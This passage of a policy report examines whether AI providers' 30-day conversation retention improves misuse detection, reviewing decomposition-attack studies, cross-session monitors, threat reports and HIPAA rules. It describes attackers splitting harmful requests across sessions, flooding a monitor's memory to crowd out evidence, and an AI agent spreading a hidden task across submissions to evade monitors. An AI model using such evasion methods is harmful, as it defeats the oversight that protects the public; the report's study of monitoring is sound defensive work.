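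Anthropic was therefore withholding new models from ZDR customers and was not secretly storing their conversations. The agreement still becomes less useful over time, because a hospital that keeps ZDR on every workspace can use only older or less capable models. The hospital may also lose protection through its suppliers if, for example, its transcription company agrees to 30 days of storage. Forrester warned that any software vendor could switch to a Mythos-class model overnight, and advised companies to tighten their contracts on data handling, logging and retention.

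A second complaint was about how long Anthropic stores data. Its list of Covered Models has given the period as "at least 30 days" since June 9, and the launch announcement promised to delete data after 30 days in "almost all cases". A commenter in the Hacker News thread that lebovic started concluded that Anthropic could keep data for as long as it wanted. The commenter added that a coding agent may send almost all of a company's code.

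Anthropic replies that it deletes data automatically after 30 days, with rare exceptions. Its general policy also sets a two-year limit on keeping content flagged as breaking its rules, so the commenter's reading goes too far for most data. The reading is more accurate for data the law requires Anthropic to keep, because the company's terms give no end date for that. A cautious hospital would plan for 30 days as the normal case and two years as a real possibility for any conversation.

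Customers also cannot tell in advance what will raise a flag. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* noted that neither company has disclosed its specific criteria for judging something unsafe or a cyberattack. Full disclosure would help attackers, but examples of common false positives would help hospitals and law firms anticipate flags at much less risk.

Regulated firms objected most to another company holding their sensitive data. Forrester linked the 30-day period to a White House order that set up a voluntary scheme for sharing new models with the government. Forrester offered no evidence for this link, and the scheme it described concerns access to models, not to customers' conversations.

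The practical objections are more convincing. A bank that adds a trusted data vendor may have to notify all its customers and update its contracts, and it has its own requirements for storing and auditing the data. Many firms must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or reports on drug safety. Even a careful, well-trained Anthropic reviewer may be someone the firm has no authority to show such a conversation to, and the tamper-proof log would record that breach but not prevent it.

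OpenAI made the same criticism in August, without naming Anthropic. It wrote that such storage requirements conflicted with many organisations' security obligations or their commitments to the people they serve. The Next Web reported that The Wall Street Journal interpreted the announcement as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers.

Anthropic had expected to lose some business. In its August risk report, quoted by Axios, it predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule. It said the decision posed real risks to its success, especially if competitors did not follow, but was essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span several requests.

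Days later, Reuters reported that Anthropic would keep the 30-day requirement but let business customers store the data on their own cloud infrastructure, a change that had been in the works for months. Anthropic had changed its position on who could hold the data but still maintained that monitoring needs a record, although some headlines said it had dropped the requirement. By November 23, enterprise customers could keep their prompts and responses on their own servers, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026).

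## Does keeping the logs improve detection? The evidence

Anthropic and OpenAI both justify cross-request monitoring by pointing to misuse that can't be detected from any single request. Neither company, in announcing its new monitoring system, said how much more misuse a provider catches with a month of stored conversations than with none. Researchers have measured something close to this, but on simulated users. The providers have described real cases without saying how many they missed.

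### Experiments with simulated users

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) wrote 50 hard biology questions, and others on cybersecurity, that safety-trained models usually refuse. They then had a weak model break each question into harmless-looking pieces and ask a stronger model about those. GPT-5 correctly answered about 1% of the biology questions when asked directly. Asking for the pieces and assembling them raised this to between 45% and 51%.

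They then tried to detect the attacker, measuring detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.60 when it judged the pieces one at a time. It reached 0.76 after the researchers trained it on examples of the same attack.

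The test with memory simulated users who had sent between 10 and 400 prompts. The monitor kept each user's 30 most suspicious prompts and judged them together. The AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard. The benefit of memory therefore depended heavily on which model judged the prompts.

Detection also depended on which prompts the monitor kept. A simpler monitor that kept only the most recent prompts worked when about half of them were harmful, but failed when the attacker mixed in many harmless ones, which displaced the harmful ones. Even the better monitor produced many more false positives under this tactic. The test was hard, though, because the harmless users were also asking about sensitive biology and cybersecurity, so they looked more like attackers than a hospital's ordinary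 users would.

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested a situation closer to the choice a provider faces. They split two harmful projects, a phishing kit and an incendiary device, into separate tasks and gave each task to a new session. Across nine models, attackers obtained at least half of what they needed in 37.4% of runs, compared with 18.7% when they asked for everything in one prompt.

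Isak and Dressman then ran three detectors, all built on the same language model, over 336 user histories. The first judged each session alone. The second kept the 20 messages that most resembled known attacks and judged them together. The third, Magnet, checked the model's answers in each session against a list of harmful capabilities that experts had written in advance, such as a form that captures passwords. It kept only a yes or no for each item and combined each user's marks across sessions.

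The published results are percentages. They exactly fit an even split of 168 attacks and 168 harmless histories, so the table gives the counts calculated from that split.

| What the detector remembers from earlier sessions | Attacks caught | Harmless histories wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75 of 168 (44.6%) | 3 of 168 |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 121 of 168 (72.0%) | 7 of 168 |
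| Yes/no marks for listed capabilities | 126 of 168 (75.0%) | 6 of 168 |

With memory, the detectors caught about 50 more attacks and raised three or four more false alarms. The two detectors with memory differed by only five attacks, too few to show which is better. This near-tie may be the most useful result for a hospital or a bank, because Magnet doesn't need the stored text. A provider could make the marks while a session runs, discard the conversation and still get nearly all of the measured benefit.

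The marks are themselves sensitive because they record what a particular user obtained. Isak and Dressman studied only two kinds of harm and assumed that each attacker kept to one account and did not adapt to the detector. The harmless half of their sample mixed real ChatGPT conversations with failed attacks, so the false-alarm rate, 6 in 168 or 3.6%, may not hold for ordinary customers. If it did, a provider with a million users would have to investigate about 36,000 innocent users.

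An attacker can also exploit a memory that holds a fixed number of messages. When Isak and Dressman filled a history with 25 copies of one attack session, the 20-message detector's catch rate fell from 59% to 43%, because the copies crowded out the other evidence. Magnet's catch rate fell less, from 73% to 66%, because repeating a capability doesn't change its yes/no mark.

More history can make detection worse. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) cites earlier work in which monitors often did better when they had less information. It also cites a study in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several code submissions. Monitors that were only given more history missed the task, and only one that tracked how suspicion built up caught it.

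Pramod and colleagues ran 17 monitors on their benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. They counted a flag as timely only if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. On requests that an attacker had split into pieces, their own monitors reached an AUC of 0.95, a measure that ignores timing, but all 17 did poorly at flagging these attacks at the right moment. Each transcript is a single conversation, which a real-time classifier could read without any stored log, so the benchmark does not measure the benefit of retention. It does show that a detector can have an excellent AUC and still flag attacks at the wrong time to be useful.

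### One day of flags and thirty days of flags

The experiments do not establish how long a provider needs to keep logs. Suppose a classifier flags 2% of ordinary requests and 10% of the requests in an attack campaign, and that an ordinary account and an attacker each send 200 requests over 30 days. The ordinary account would be expected to get 4 flags and the attacker 20, a clear difference. Over a single day, the expected numbers are 0.13 and 0.67. Even the attacker would get no flags on about half of all days, so one day's record does little to distinguish the two.

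However, a provider that keeps logs for only one day still gets 30 separate chances a month to detect misuse. To make the comparison fair, the table allows for this and uses rules that each wrongly flag about 1% of ordinary accounts a month. This assumes that requests arrive steadily and that the classifier's errors are independent.

| What the provider remembers | When it investigates | Ordinary accounts investigated in a month | Campaigns caught in a month |
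|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any flag | 98% | Nearly all |
| Flags from one day | 3 flags in a day | 1.1% | 60% |
| Flags from one week | 5 flags in a week | 1.1% | 94% |
| Flags from 30 days | 10 flags in 30 days | 0.8% | Over 99% |

A provider that kept no logs would have to investigate almost every user. Keeping logs for one day is a large improvement, and keeping them for a week adds most of the remaining benefit. The 30-day rule catches the most campaigns, but not quickly, because a campaign would typically reach its tenth flag around day 15.

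These figures depend on the attacker's pace. If the attacker sent all 200 requests in one afternoon, the 20 flags would arrive together and one day of retention would be enough. If the two accounts each sent only 20 requests a month, a rule of 3 flags in 30 days would catch about a third of campaigns, with the same rate of false alarms.

Real campaigns vary at least this much. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude at peak rates of several operations per second. A provider would need only a very short history of logs to notice that. At the other extreme, in 2026 a researcher in a region that Anthropic does not serve used Claude to plan experiments on bird flu over several weeks, in thousands of messages.

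Everything in the table requires only a count of flags for each account, so the provider doesn't have to keep any prompts. Anthropic already keeps its classifiers' results for customers with ZDR. The case for storing conversations therefore depends on what a provider can do with the text that it can't do with a count.

### What the text adds to a count

A provider that keeps the logs can search old conversations with a new classifier. A stored flag records the output of the classifier that was running at the time. If a campaign uses a technique that this classifier doesn't recognise, its conversations are flagged at the ordinary rate of 2%. The expected count is then 4 flags for both the attacker and an ordinary customer, and a longer window does not help tell them apart. If the provider trains a better classifier two weeks later, it can run the new classifier only on conversations it has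 kept. Magnet's marks have the same weakness, because a capability that experts add to the list in December does not appear in November's marks.

Text can also link accounts that have nothing else in common, although the evidence that this matters is mixed. Many of the links in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) come from other data, such as a VPN exit shared by two surveillance operations or a proxy shared with accounts that Anthropic had already banned. But the users in an influence operation tied to an Iranian opposition group shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible coordination. Anthropic found the same playbook in every workspace, which it could hardly have learned from timestamps and flags.

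The text of logs also helps clear false alarms, because a toxicology laboratory and an attacker can have the same flag count over any length of time. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have served both peaceful and harmful ends. A count of flags could not have separated them. The drawback is that the search mostly exposed harmless research.

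Finally, a provider can use stored text to identify victims. After the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic notified the affected organisations, whose names would not appear in a count of flags. It also had to work out which attacks had succeeded, because Claude had often exaggerated its results to the attackers, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. Anthropic confirmed that the attackers had broken into a handful of roughly 30 targets. This work comes after detection, so a study that counts only the campaigns a monitor catches would not measure this benefit of stored text.

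To identify victims or clear a false alarm, a provider needs the conversations around a flag, not a month of everybody's conversations, and Brown and colleagues' monitor worked with 30 prompts per user. Searching with a new classifier requires keeping everybody's conversations, because the provider cannot know in advance which ones it will later want to check.

### What threat reports can and cannot show

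Anthropic's threat reports are the most detailed public record of real misuse. The September report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one of them, an espionage operation against about 50 organisations, Chinese-speaking operators ran several projects in parallel, with one agent dividing the work among many others. The operators kept target lists and stolen passwords from one session to the next, so they had information from earlier sessions that a check on a single request would lack.

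Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, used this operation to illustrate why a provider might need to look across requests. That reading is reasonable, but Anthropic does not say what first drew its attention to the group or how far back its investigators had to look, although it does say what first raised the alarm in several other cases.

| Operation | What first drew Anthropic's attention | What the investigation found |
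|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about 30 organisations, 2025 | The sustained activity of the attack | The extent of the campaign, mapped over ten days |
| Espionage against about 50 organisations, 2026 | Not stated | Parallel projects with shared tools |
| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | A tip from outside investigators | A daily production line for radio and online news |
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | A tip from OpenAI | Batches of 50 posts written to look spontaneous |
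| Grant application for research to enhance a virus | A classifier blocked a single request | A platform serving dozens of researchers from regions Anthropic does not serve |

Anthropic found both operations only after an outsider alerted it. Stored conversations may have helped its staff confirm the tips, but had not been enough for them to detect the operations without the tips, a limit that successful detections cannot show.

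The virus case is the strongest evidence against ZDR in the report. The platform used a service with ZDR to hide what its customers were asking. After Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, the operator returned within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners that offered ZDR. But the first alarm came from a check on a single request, which needs no log, and the classifier blocked all the exchanges associated with that request. Anthropic also had something to investigate because the platform's developers used other accounts, without ZDR, for their own work.

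Other cases show that splitting up a request also helps users get past safeguards outside the laboratory. An Iranian group used Claude to build malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten of its openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less effective when the group later spread the work over smaller sessions. In a dating-app fraud, more than 4,700 invented personas spoke to at least 25,000 people in two weeks, and no single exchange revealed the deception. A provider could still have noticed this operation without storing the text, because its 2.36 million messages would have stood out in a simple count.

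None of this shows what share of operations providers detect, because nobody knows how many took place. If Anthropic caught 40 operations, there might have been 50 in total or 5,000. The company also chose its cases for being notable and novel, and says they are not typical misuse. It does not compare similar operations with and without stored conversations, so a reader can't tell whether keeping the logs helped catch them.

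Only one case of misuse in the report, a distillation case, involved Fable or Mythos models, the only ones the June rule covers. Perhaps the stronger safeguards on those models deterred attackers. Fable 5 was also available for only about two of the nine months the report covers, so there was less time to misuse it.

Most of the offenders used fraudulent accounts, resellers or other people's credentials. The June rule extended storage only to the traffic of organisations with ZDR, such as hospitals and banks, which are rarely the attackers. Storing their conversations would mostly help catch people using their stolen keys and resellers who conceal themselves behind their services.

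One criminal group used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and a French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The activist's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with the legitimate owners' requests, which would make the campaign harder to spot from volume alone. Anthropic does not say whether any of the owners had ZDR, so these cases don't show how much the June rule reduced the threat from stolen keys.

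### How late the discoveries come

The value of a 30-day log also depends on how long a provider takes to discover a problem. Discovery can be quick when a classifier detects the problem. Anthropic's classifier blocked the virus application in May 2026, and the company finished its first investigation the same month. The campaigns that ran on stolen keys for three or four weeks would also fit, or nearly fit, within 30 days.

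Anthropic made other discoveries too late for a 30-day log to hold all the relevant conversations. One member of a group working for Russian state media spread false claims about Moldova's president before the country's election on September 28, 2025. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December onwards, so the company acted at least two months after the vote. By then, a 30-day log would have held conversations from before the vote only if something had flagged them. When Anthropic searched its outside raters' traffic for dangerous biology requests, the gap in its checks had lasted almost a year, so a 30-day log would have covered only the last month of it.

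These examples are also biased toward quick discoveries, because they can't include cases that nobody has discovered yet. The typical delay is therefore probably longer than in the published cases.

Anthropic explains the 30-day rule without saying why it chose 30 days instead of 7 or 90. Seven days was nearly as good as 30 in the example with steady requests, but 30 was not enough for the Moldovan conversations. The right period depends on how quickly attackers work and how long investigators take to notice them, and Anthropic has not published the distribution of either.

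Some attacks happen too fast for any log to prevent. In the September report, one group of criminals went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A monitor that searches the log the next morning can help the victim recover and stop the attackers from reusing the account, but by then the attackers have already taken the data.

### A precedent from telephone records

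No experiment has tested whether keeping AI logs improves detection, but Germany went through something similar with telecommunications records. From 2008, German law required telecommunications companies to store records of who had contacted whom and when, but not what they said, for six months. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the law down in March 2010. In a study for the German government published in 2012, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law compared the share of crimes that police cleared up before, during and after the storage period. They found no sign that losing the records had lowered that share.

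This is weak evidence that the records were useless, because the measure was broad. Most crimes are thefts, frauds and assaults that police solve, or fail to solve, without telephone records. If the records had solved one extra crime in every thousand, a clearance rate of 55.0% would have become 55.1%, and normal year-to-year variation would have hidden the difference. The study does make it unlikely that storage had a large effect on crime as a whole, as supporters of such laws sometimes implied it would.

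The comparison with AI is loose. The German companies stored metadata, while AI providers want to store the conversations themselves. Because a provider looks for a few kinds of serious misuse among its own customers, it could choose a much more precise measure than a national clearance rate. It would still need to compare the results with a period or a group of customers without storage.

### The test that would settle it

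A provider could test whether keeping logs improves detection by replaying misuse campaigns it has already confirmed. It would mix the full records of those campaigns with the records of harmless accounts and run the same monitor on them four times. The first run would process each conversation separately, with no history, and the others would include 1, 7 and 30 days of history. The provider would adjust the threshold in each run to keep the false-positive rate the same, then report the share of campaigns caught.

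Monitors need to be tested at a realistic false-positive rate. Pramod and colleagues report results at a rate of up to 10%, which is reasonable for comparing monitors in a laboratory. But at 10%, a provider with a million accounts would have as many as 100,000 innocent customers to investigate, compared with 100 at a rate of 1 in 10,000. Keeping logs longer might help a great deal at one of these rates and hardly at all at the other, so the provider should publish results for more than one.

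It should also run the test twice, once with the stored text and once with only the classifiers' results or marks like Magnet's. The difference in results would measure how much keeping conversations adds over keeping only a record about them. For a hospital deciding whether to give up ZDR, this number matters more than the overall benefit of memory.

Three details would affect how far anyone could trust the result. The provider found some of the confirmed cases by searching its logs, so a test on the confirmed cases alone would favour keeping logs for longer. The test would be less biased if it also included operations that outsiders reported and mock campaigns that hired testers ran without warning the monitoring team. The harmless accounts should include laboratories and security companies, since these cause the false alarms that are hardest to clear. The provider should also record whether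 each flag came before or after the harm, as Pramod and colleagues do, because if a theft took three hours, a flag on day 29 is useful mainly for the investigation.

A provider also cannot normally rebuild an old month in full, because after 30 days it has kept only the conversations it flagged and deleted the harmless ones around them. It could run the test on the current month, or start now and compare the monitors as new cases arrive. A single month would probably not be enough. If there were 50 campaigns, and the monitors caught 40 with 30 days of logs and 35 with seven, the difference would be only five cases.

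Outside tips could provide a rough check in the meantime. If outsiders reported 20 operations and the provider's monitor had already flagged 12 of them, the monitor would be catching about 60% of the operations that outsiders notice. Anthropic and OpenAI already exchange such tips, as in the Kenyan case, so each could test the other's monitoring with little effort and without reading any more conversations.

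Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reported a replay test when announcing its new monitoring system, and Anthropic's explanation of the 30-day rule does not include one. The results would be a few percentages for each window, so publishing them would reveal no customer content. They might show attackers roughly how slowly they need to work to avoid detection, which is a legitimate reason to withhold the exact thresholds, although Anthropic has already disclosed that it keeps conversations for 30 days.

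## Health data: what HIPAA allows a provider to keep

HIPAA, the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, does not forbid an AI provider to store patients' data, though many people in health care believe it does. Its rules set no maximum storage period for the provider. They require a contract, restrict what the provider may do with the data, and require it to protect the data and, where feasible, return or destroy them when the contract ends.

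ChatGPT for Healthcare, which OpenAI sells for use with patient data, shows how much storage HIPAA allows. OpenAI keeps conversations for the whole term of the contract unless the customer deletes them or chooses a shorter period, according to its *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026).

### When an AI provider becomes a business associate

HIPAA applies to health plans, clearinghouses that process billing data, and doctors and hospitals that bill electronically. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), a company that creates, receives, maintains or transmits protected health information (PHI), meaning identifiable health information, on behalf of one of them is a business associate. An AI provider that summarises a patient's note for a hospital has received PHI even if it deletes the note a second later. Zero data retention (ZDR) therefore does not take the provider outside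 HIPAA, and the hospital still needs a business associate agreement (BAA) with it.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA, exempts "conduits" such as the postal service. Its cloud computing guidance limits this exemption to companies that only transmit information, with at most the temporary storage that transmission requires. A model that reads a note and writes a summary does more than transmit it, so its provider could not plausibly claim the exemption, even with zero data retention.

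A hospital that has a cloud company store PHI without a BAA violates the rules. HHS settled with Oregon Health & Science University, which had put the records of more than 3,000 people on a cloud server without one. The vendor must follow the rules too, even if it never signed a BAA. It has a defence if it did not know about the PHI and corrects the problem within 30 days of when it knew or should have known. Monitoring weakens that defence, because a company that searches stored conversations for misuse could hardly argue that it had overlooked thousands of patient notes.

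HIPAA does not protect test results that a patient pastes into a consumer chatbot, because the chatbot's maker is not working for her hospital. If her doctor pastes them into the same chatbot, the hospital may be violating HIPAA, which generally requires a business associate agreement (BAA) with any vendor that handles patient data on its behalf. OpenAI's BAA does not cover its consumer plans or ChatGPT Business.

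### What the contract must contain

HHS publishes a sample BAA with a list of ten required terms. The contract must state what the vendor may do with PHI. It must require the vendor to protect the data, report any use the contract does not allow, hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions, and give HHS access to its records. When the contract ends, the vendor must return or destroy all PHI "if feasible". None of the ten terms limits storage while the contract runs.

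The sample offers two versions of the closing clause. Under the first, the vendor keeps no copies. Under the second, it may keep the PHI it needs for its own management or legal responsibilities, as long as it continues to protect the data and destroys them when it no longer needs them. Anthropic can keep flagged conversations for up to two years, so the choice of clause could determine whether a hospital that leaves can have its flagged notes deleted. OpenAI (2024) promised in its November 2024 contract to certify that it had returned or destroyed all PHI, but only if the customer asked in writing.

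HIPAA also requires vendors to limit most uses of PHI to the minimum necessary for the purpose. The providers' contracts make the hospital responsible for much of this. In OpenAI's 2024 contract, both sides agree that the PHI the customer sends is the minimum OpenAI needs. Under Anthropic's 2024 contract, the company may rely on the customer's instructions to decide what is necessary. A careful hospital would therefore have its software remove names, addresses and record numbers before sending a note.

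If the hospital de-identifies the text to HIPAA's standard, the rules no longer restrict it, and the provider could keep it indefinitely. Free-text notes are difficult to de-identify. The usual method removes 18 kinds of identifier, including most dates, but a rare disease or an unusual accident may still reveal who the patient is.

### Whether safety monitoring is a permitted use

A business associate may generally do with PHI only what the hospital could do itself. However, the rule, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, lets the contract allow the vendor to use PHI, if necessary, for its own "proper management and administration" or to carry out its legal responsibilities. This clause is optional, and OpenAI and Anthropic both included it in their 2024 contracts.

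HHS wrote its sample contract in 2013 and last reviewed its cloud guidance in December 2022. Neither covers searching AI conversations for misuse, so providers have to argue from the general wording.

Their argument is strongest when monitoring protects the hospital. Business associates must identify and respond to suspected security incidents, including attempts at unauthorised access. Using a hospital's stolen key to reach its data through the model is such an incident, so a provider that detects it is doing what HIPAA requires. Reporting child sexual abuse material where the law requires it falls under legal responsibilities. The clause fits less naturally with monitoring that compares one hospital's conversations with those of unrelated accounts, or that looks for competitors copying the model.

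The words "if necessary" are the main difficulty for providers. OpenAI offers ZDR on its frontier models, which suggests that a company can run such a service without storing conversations for a month. Anthropic could argue that its logs reveal attacks spread over many requests, but Isak and Dressman's yes/no marks worked about as well as stored messages. Anthropic's better argument is that it cannot run a new classifier on deleted text, which HHS might accept as a sufficient need.

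A 30-day log with automated checks and tightly limited human review probably fits the clause. Keeping a harmless toxicology note for two years because a classifier wrongly flagged it is much harder to defend. Training a safety classifier on patients' notes is harder still to defend, unless the provider de-identifies them first. HHS advises the parties to specify in the contract whether the provider may do this.

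This clause restricts disclosing PHI to others more than using it. The law must require the disclosure, or the recipient must give reasonable assurances that it will keep the information confidential. A provider that volunteered a patient's conversation to the police would struggle to meet either condition, so it would need another permission in HIPAA and in its contract.

### The logs that HIPAA requires

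HIPAA's Security Rule also requires hospitals and business associates to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic PHI. These "audit controls" cover matters such as who opened which record and when, but they do not require anyone to keep the text of every prompt.

An AI provider's abuse monitoring log is a poor substitute for the hospital's own audit log. Under OpenAI's guide, the customer is responsible for monitoring its users and may not use the service to maintain patients' official records. Under zero data retention, the hospital's log may be the only evidence of which doctor sent which patient's note. If the hospital also stores the prompts, it creates a second collection of protected health information that it has to protect.

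### What encryption keys change

Some cloud vendors store PHI that they cannot read because only the customer has the key. HHS calls this a "no-view service" and still treats the vendor as a business associate. HHS explains that encryption stops unauthorised people from reading the data but does not stop malware from corrupting it or ensure that doctors can access it in an emergency.

A hospital that manages its own encryption keys still needs a business associate agreement (BAA) with its AI provider. The provider has to read a clinical note to answer a question about it, which makes it a business associate even before it stores anything. If the hospital keeps the logs in its own cloud account, the cloud company is also a business associate.

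A vendor that is a hospital's business associate must tell the hospital about a breach of unsecured PHI, and the hospital must then tell the patients. The vendor does not have to report the theft of encrypted logs if the encryption meets HHS's standard and the thieves did not also take the key. A system that decrypts the logs to search them for misuse is therefore a weak point, because a thief who breaks into it might get the readable text or the key.

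Who holds the encryption keys can also affect how the customer and vendor divide the security work. If only the customer controls who can view the data, the two sides can agree that the customer will handle user authentication. The vendor must still protect the administrative tools that run its servers. HHS advises both sides to put the division in writing and takes it into account in any later investigation.

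### How the providers' terms moved away from zero retention

The belief that HIPAA requires zero data retention may come partly from AI providers' contracts. In November 2024, OpenAI's business associate agreement covered its API only when used with zero retention. The same agreement covered ChatGPT Enterprise, which saves users' conversations, so the API restriction was OpenAI's choice, not a HIPAA requirement.

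By January 2026, OpenAI (2026) accepted either ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring for the API and told customers that eligible endpoints could process PHI "even if data is retained". OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* now lists file uploads and overnight batch jobs, which both require storage, among the endpoints that may process PHI. It excludes live web search.

OpenAI's business associate agreement still requires one of four arrangements, which the company calls Modified Retention. Two are Zero Data Retention and Modified Abuse Monitoring. The other two are OpenAI's substitutes for them. One keeps encrypted logs that its staff normally cannot access, and the other, Safety Retention, lets staff read flagged content.

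Signing the BAA doesn't guarantee ZDR. Unless the customer has signed separate retention terms, OpenAI can choose which of the four applies. Organisations with enough history on the API can accept the standard BAA in their account settings, and a small clinic that does so could end up with Safety Retention without negotiating anything. OpenAI also warns that accepting the agreement does not by itself make an application compliant.

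Under all four arrangements, OpenAI keeps the results of its safety checks, which include dates, counts and confidence scores but no customer content. A contract between MQO Research and OpenAI (2024) allowed OpenAI to keep these results indefinitely. If the results indicate "persistent or material violations", OpenAI can end the BAA, and the hospital must then stop sending PHI through the API. This is a particular risk for a poison control centre, because a classifier might flag its ordinary questions as misuse.

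Anthropic's terms have changed similarly. Its earlier API agreements relied on ZDR, according to Aptible, a hosting company, and agreements from April 2026 added an API option that allows storage. The table combines the configurations in Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* with its newer wording on ZDR. The last column shows whether each configuration gives access to Covered Models such as Fable.

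| How the hospital uses Claude | Retention setting | Does the BAA apply? | Covered Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA-ready API | Standard | Yes | Yes |
| Regular API | ZDR | Yes | Only if Anthropic authorises it |
| Regular API | Standard | No | Yes |
| Chat on a HIPAA-ready Enterprise plan | Standard | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code on an Enterprise plan, HIPAA configuration applied | Standard | Yes | Yes |
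| Claude Code on an Enterprise plan | ZDR | Yes | Only if Anthropic authorises it |
| Claude Code on an Enterprise plan, no HIPAA configuration | Standard | No | Yes |

The third row is the easiest to get wrong. A hospital with ZDR on the regular API can use Fable by turning on storage for a single workspace, but Anthropic's BAA does not cover that workspace. The model will still answer questions about patients there, and each of those exchanges will violate the hospital's obligations. To use Fable with PHI under standard storage, the hospital needs a separate HIPAA-ready API organisation, because Anthropic does not allow HIPAA readiness and ZDR in the same organisation.

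Anthropic is stricter than OpenAI about features that store data. Its HIPAA-ready API blocks batch jobs, file uploads and code execution. Its guidance is less clear on whether the BAA covers services bought through another company's cloud. One help page excludes them, but Anthropic elsewhere lists Claude in Microsoft Foundry as covered. A hospital that uses Foundry should get written confirmation of whether the BAA applies.

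### Addiction records and psychotherapy notes

Federal rules known as 42 CFR Part 2 protect the records of federally assisted addiction treatment programmes more strictly than HIPAA does. A revision that programmes have had to follow since February 2026 brought Part 2 closer to HIPAA, and a patient can now give one consent for all future uses of their records for treatment, payment and health care operations.

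Without that consent, a programme can still share the records a vendor needs to serve it, but the vendor must agree in writing to follow Part 2 and to resist in court any attempt to obtain them. It is doubtful that keeping a month of logs to find misuse is necessary to serve the programme, since the logs mainly protect the vendor and the public.

Part 2 also generally bars the use of these records against the patient in legal proceedings without the patient's consent or a court order. Addiction notes may describe how a patient bought or made drugs, and a classifier might flag them. A provider that passed such a note to the police could break Part 2 as well as HIPAA.

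Psychotherapy notes have extra protection under HIPAA. They are a therapist's own notes on what a patient said in counselling, and the therapist must keep them separate from the medical record. Most uses and disclosures require the patient's written authorisation. The exceptions include the therapist's own use for treatment, but not a provider's monitoring of its AI service. The authorisation requirement takes priority over other parts of HIPAA's Privacy Rule, so the provider cannot avoid it by relying on the general clause about its own management. A clinic would be wise to keep these notes out of any service that stores prompts.

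The extra protection does not cover diagnoses, treatment plans or summaries of progress. If an AI tool records a therapy session and files a summary in the patient's ordinary chart, that summary is ordinary PHI.

### The delayed Security Rule

In January 2025, HHS proposed the largest revision of the Security Rule in more than a decade. Encryption of stored PHI is currently "addressable", so an organisation can use an alternative if it documents why encryption would not be reasonable. The proposal would remove the distinction between required and addressable measures, according to Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*. It would also require business associates to verify their technical safeguards to customers in writing every year. HHS does not currently require vendors to document their security for customers or let customers audit it.

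HHS had planned to finish the rule in May 2026. It now lists July 2027 as its target, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). The proposal drew more than 4,700 comments, many about cost. The EHR Association, a trade group for makers of electronic health records, estimated in *The Security Snooze Button* (2026) that the work would take one company more than 12,700 hours. It also objected, in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026), that the proposal requires encryption to "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any.

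A separate, final change to the Privacy Rule takes effect on January 19, 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, lists its main provisions as a 15-day deadline for giving patients their records, free transfers to health apps and easier sharing with social services. These provisions concern access and sharing, not how long an AI provider may keep a prompt.

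### Why hospitals still ask for zero retention

A hospital that may lawfully let a provider store PHI still has to deal with the consequences of a theft. If it sends 2,000 notes a day, each about a different patient, a provider with 30-day storage holds about 60,000 notes at any time. Under an agreement like Anthropic's ZDR, which allows two-year storage of flagged content, a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of notes would leave the provider holding about 1,460. ZDR would cut the number of patients at risk by about 98%, but the remaining notes could be stored for two years instead of 30 days.

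After a breach, the hospital has to write to every affected patient and, if there are more than 500, usually tell HHS and the local news media as well. OpenAI's 2024 contract capped its liability at $1 million or three times the customer's annual payments, whichever was greater. If a customer with a $1 million cap had a breach affecting 60,000 patients, that would come to about $17 per patient for letters, legal advice and any claims.

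Contracts with other organisations can also rule out storage. A transcription company that serves 200 hospitals must honour its agreement with each one, and its AI provider becomes its subcontractor. OpenAI's 2024 contract made such a company promise that neither it nor its clients had agreed to restrictions on PHI that would affect OpenAI's use of the data. If one of the 200 hospitals forbids storage by outside vendors, the company has to separate that hospital's traffic or use ZDR for everyone. Anthropic says its new system for customer-held logs is meant for organisations whose obligations make storage by Anthropic "difficult", which would include this company.

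A hospital usually cannot check whether a provider is keeping its promise of zero data retention (ZDR), because HIPAA gives the hospital no right to inspect the provider's servers. ZDR is still attractive because a broken promise about one day's notes exposes far fewer patients than a broken promise about a month's.

The effect on patient trust is harder to measure. Hospitals do not need a patient's consent to share PHI with a business associate, so most patients will never learn which AI company processed their notes. If a patient discovers that a reviewer at a technology company read about her miscarriage because a classifier wrongly flagged her notes, she may not care that the contract allowed it. She may also tell her doctor less next time, including things the doctor needs to know to treat her.

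## European law: data protection limits and logging duties

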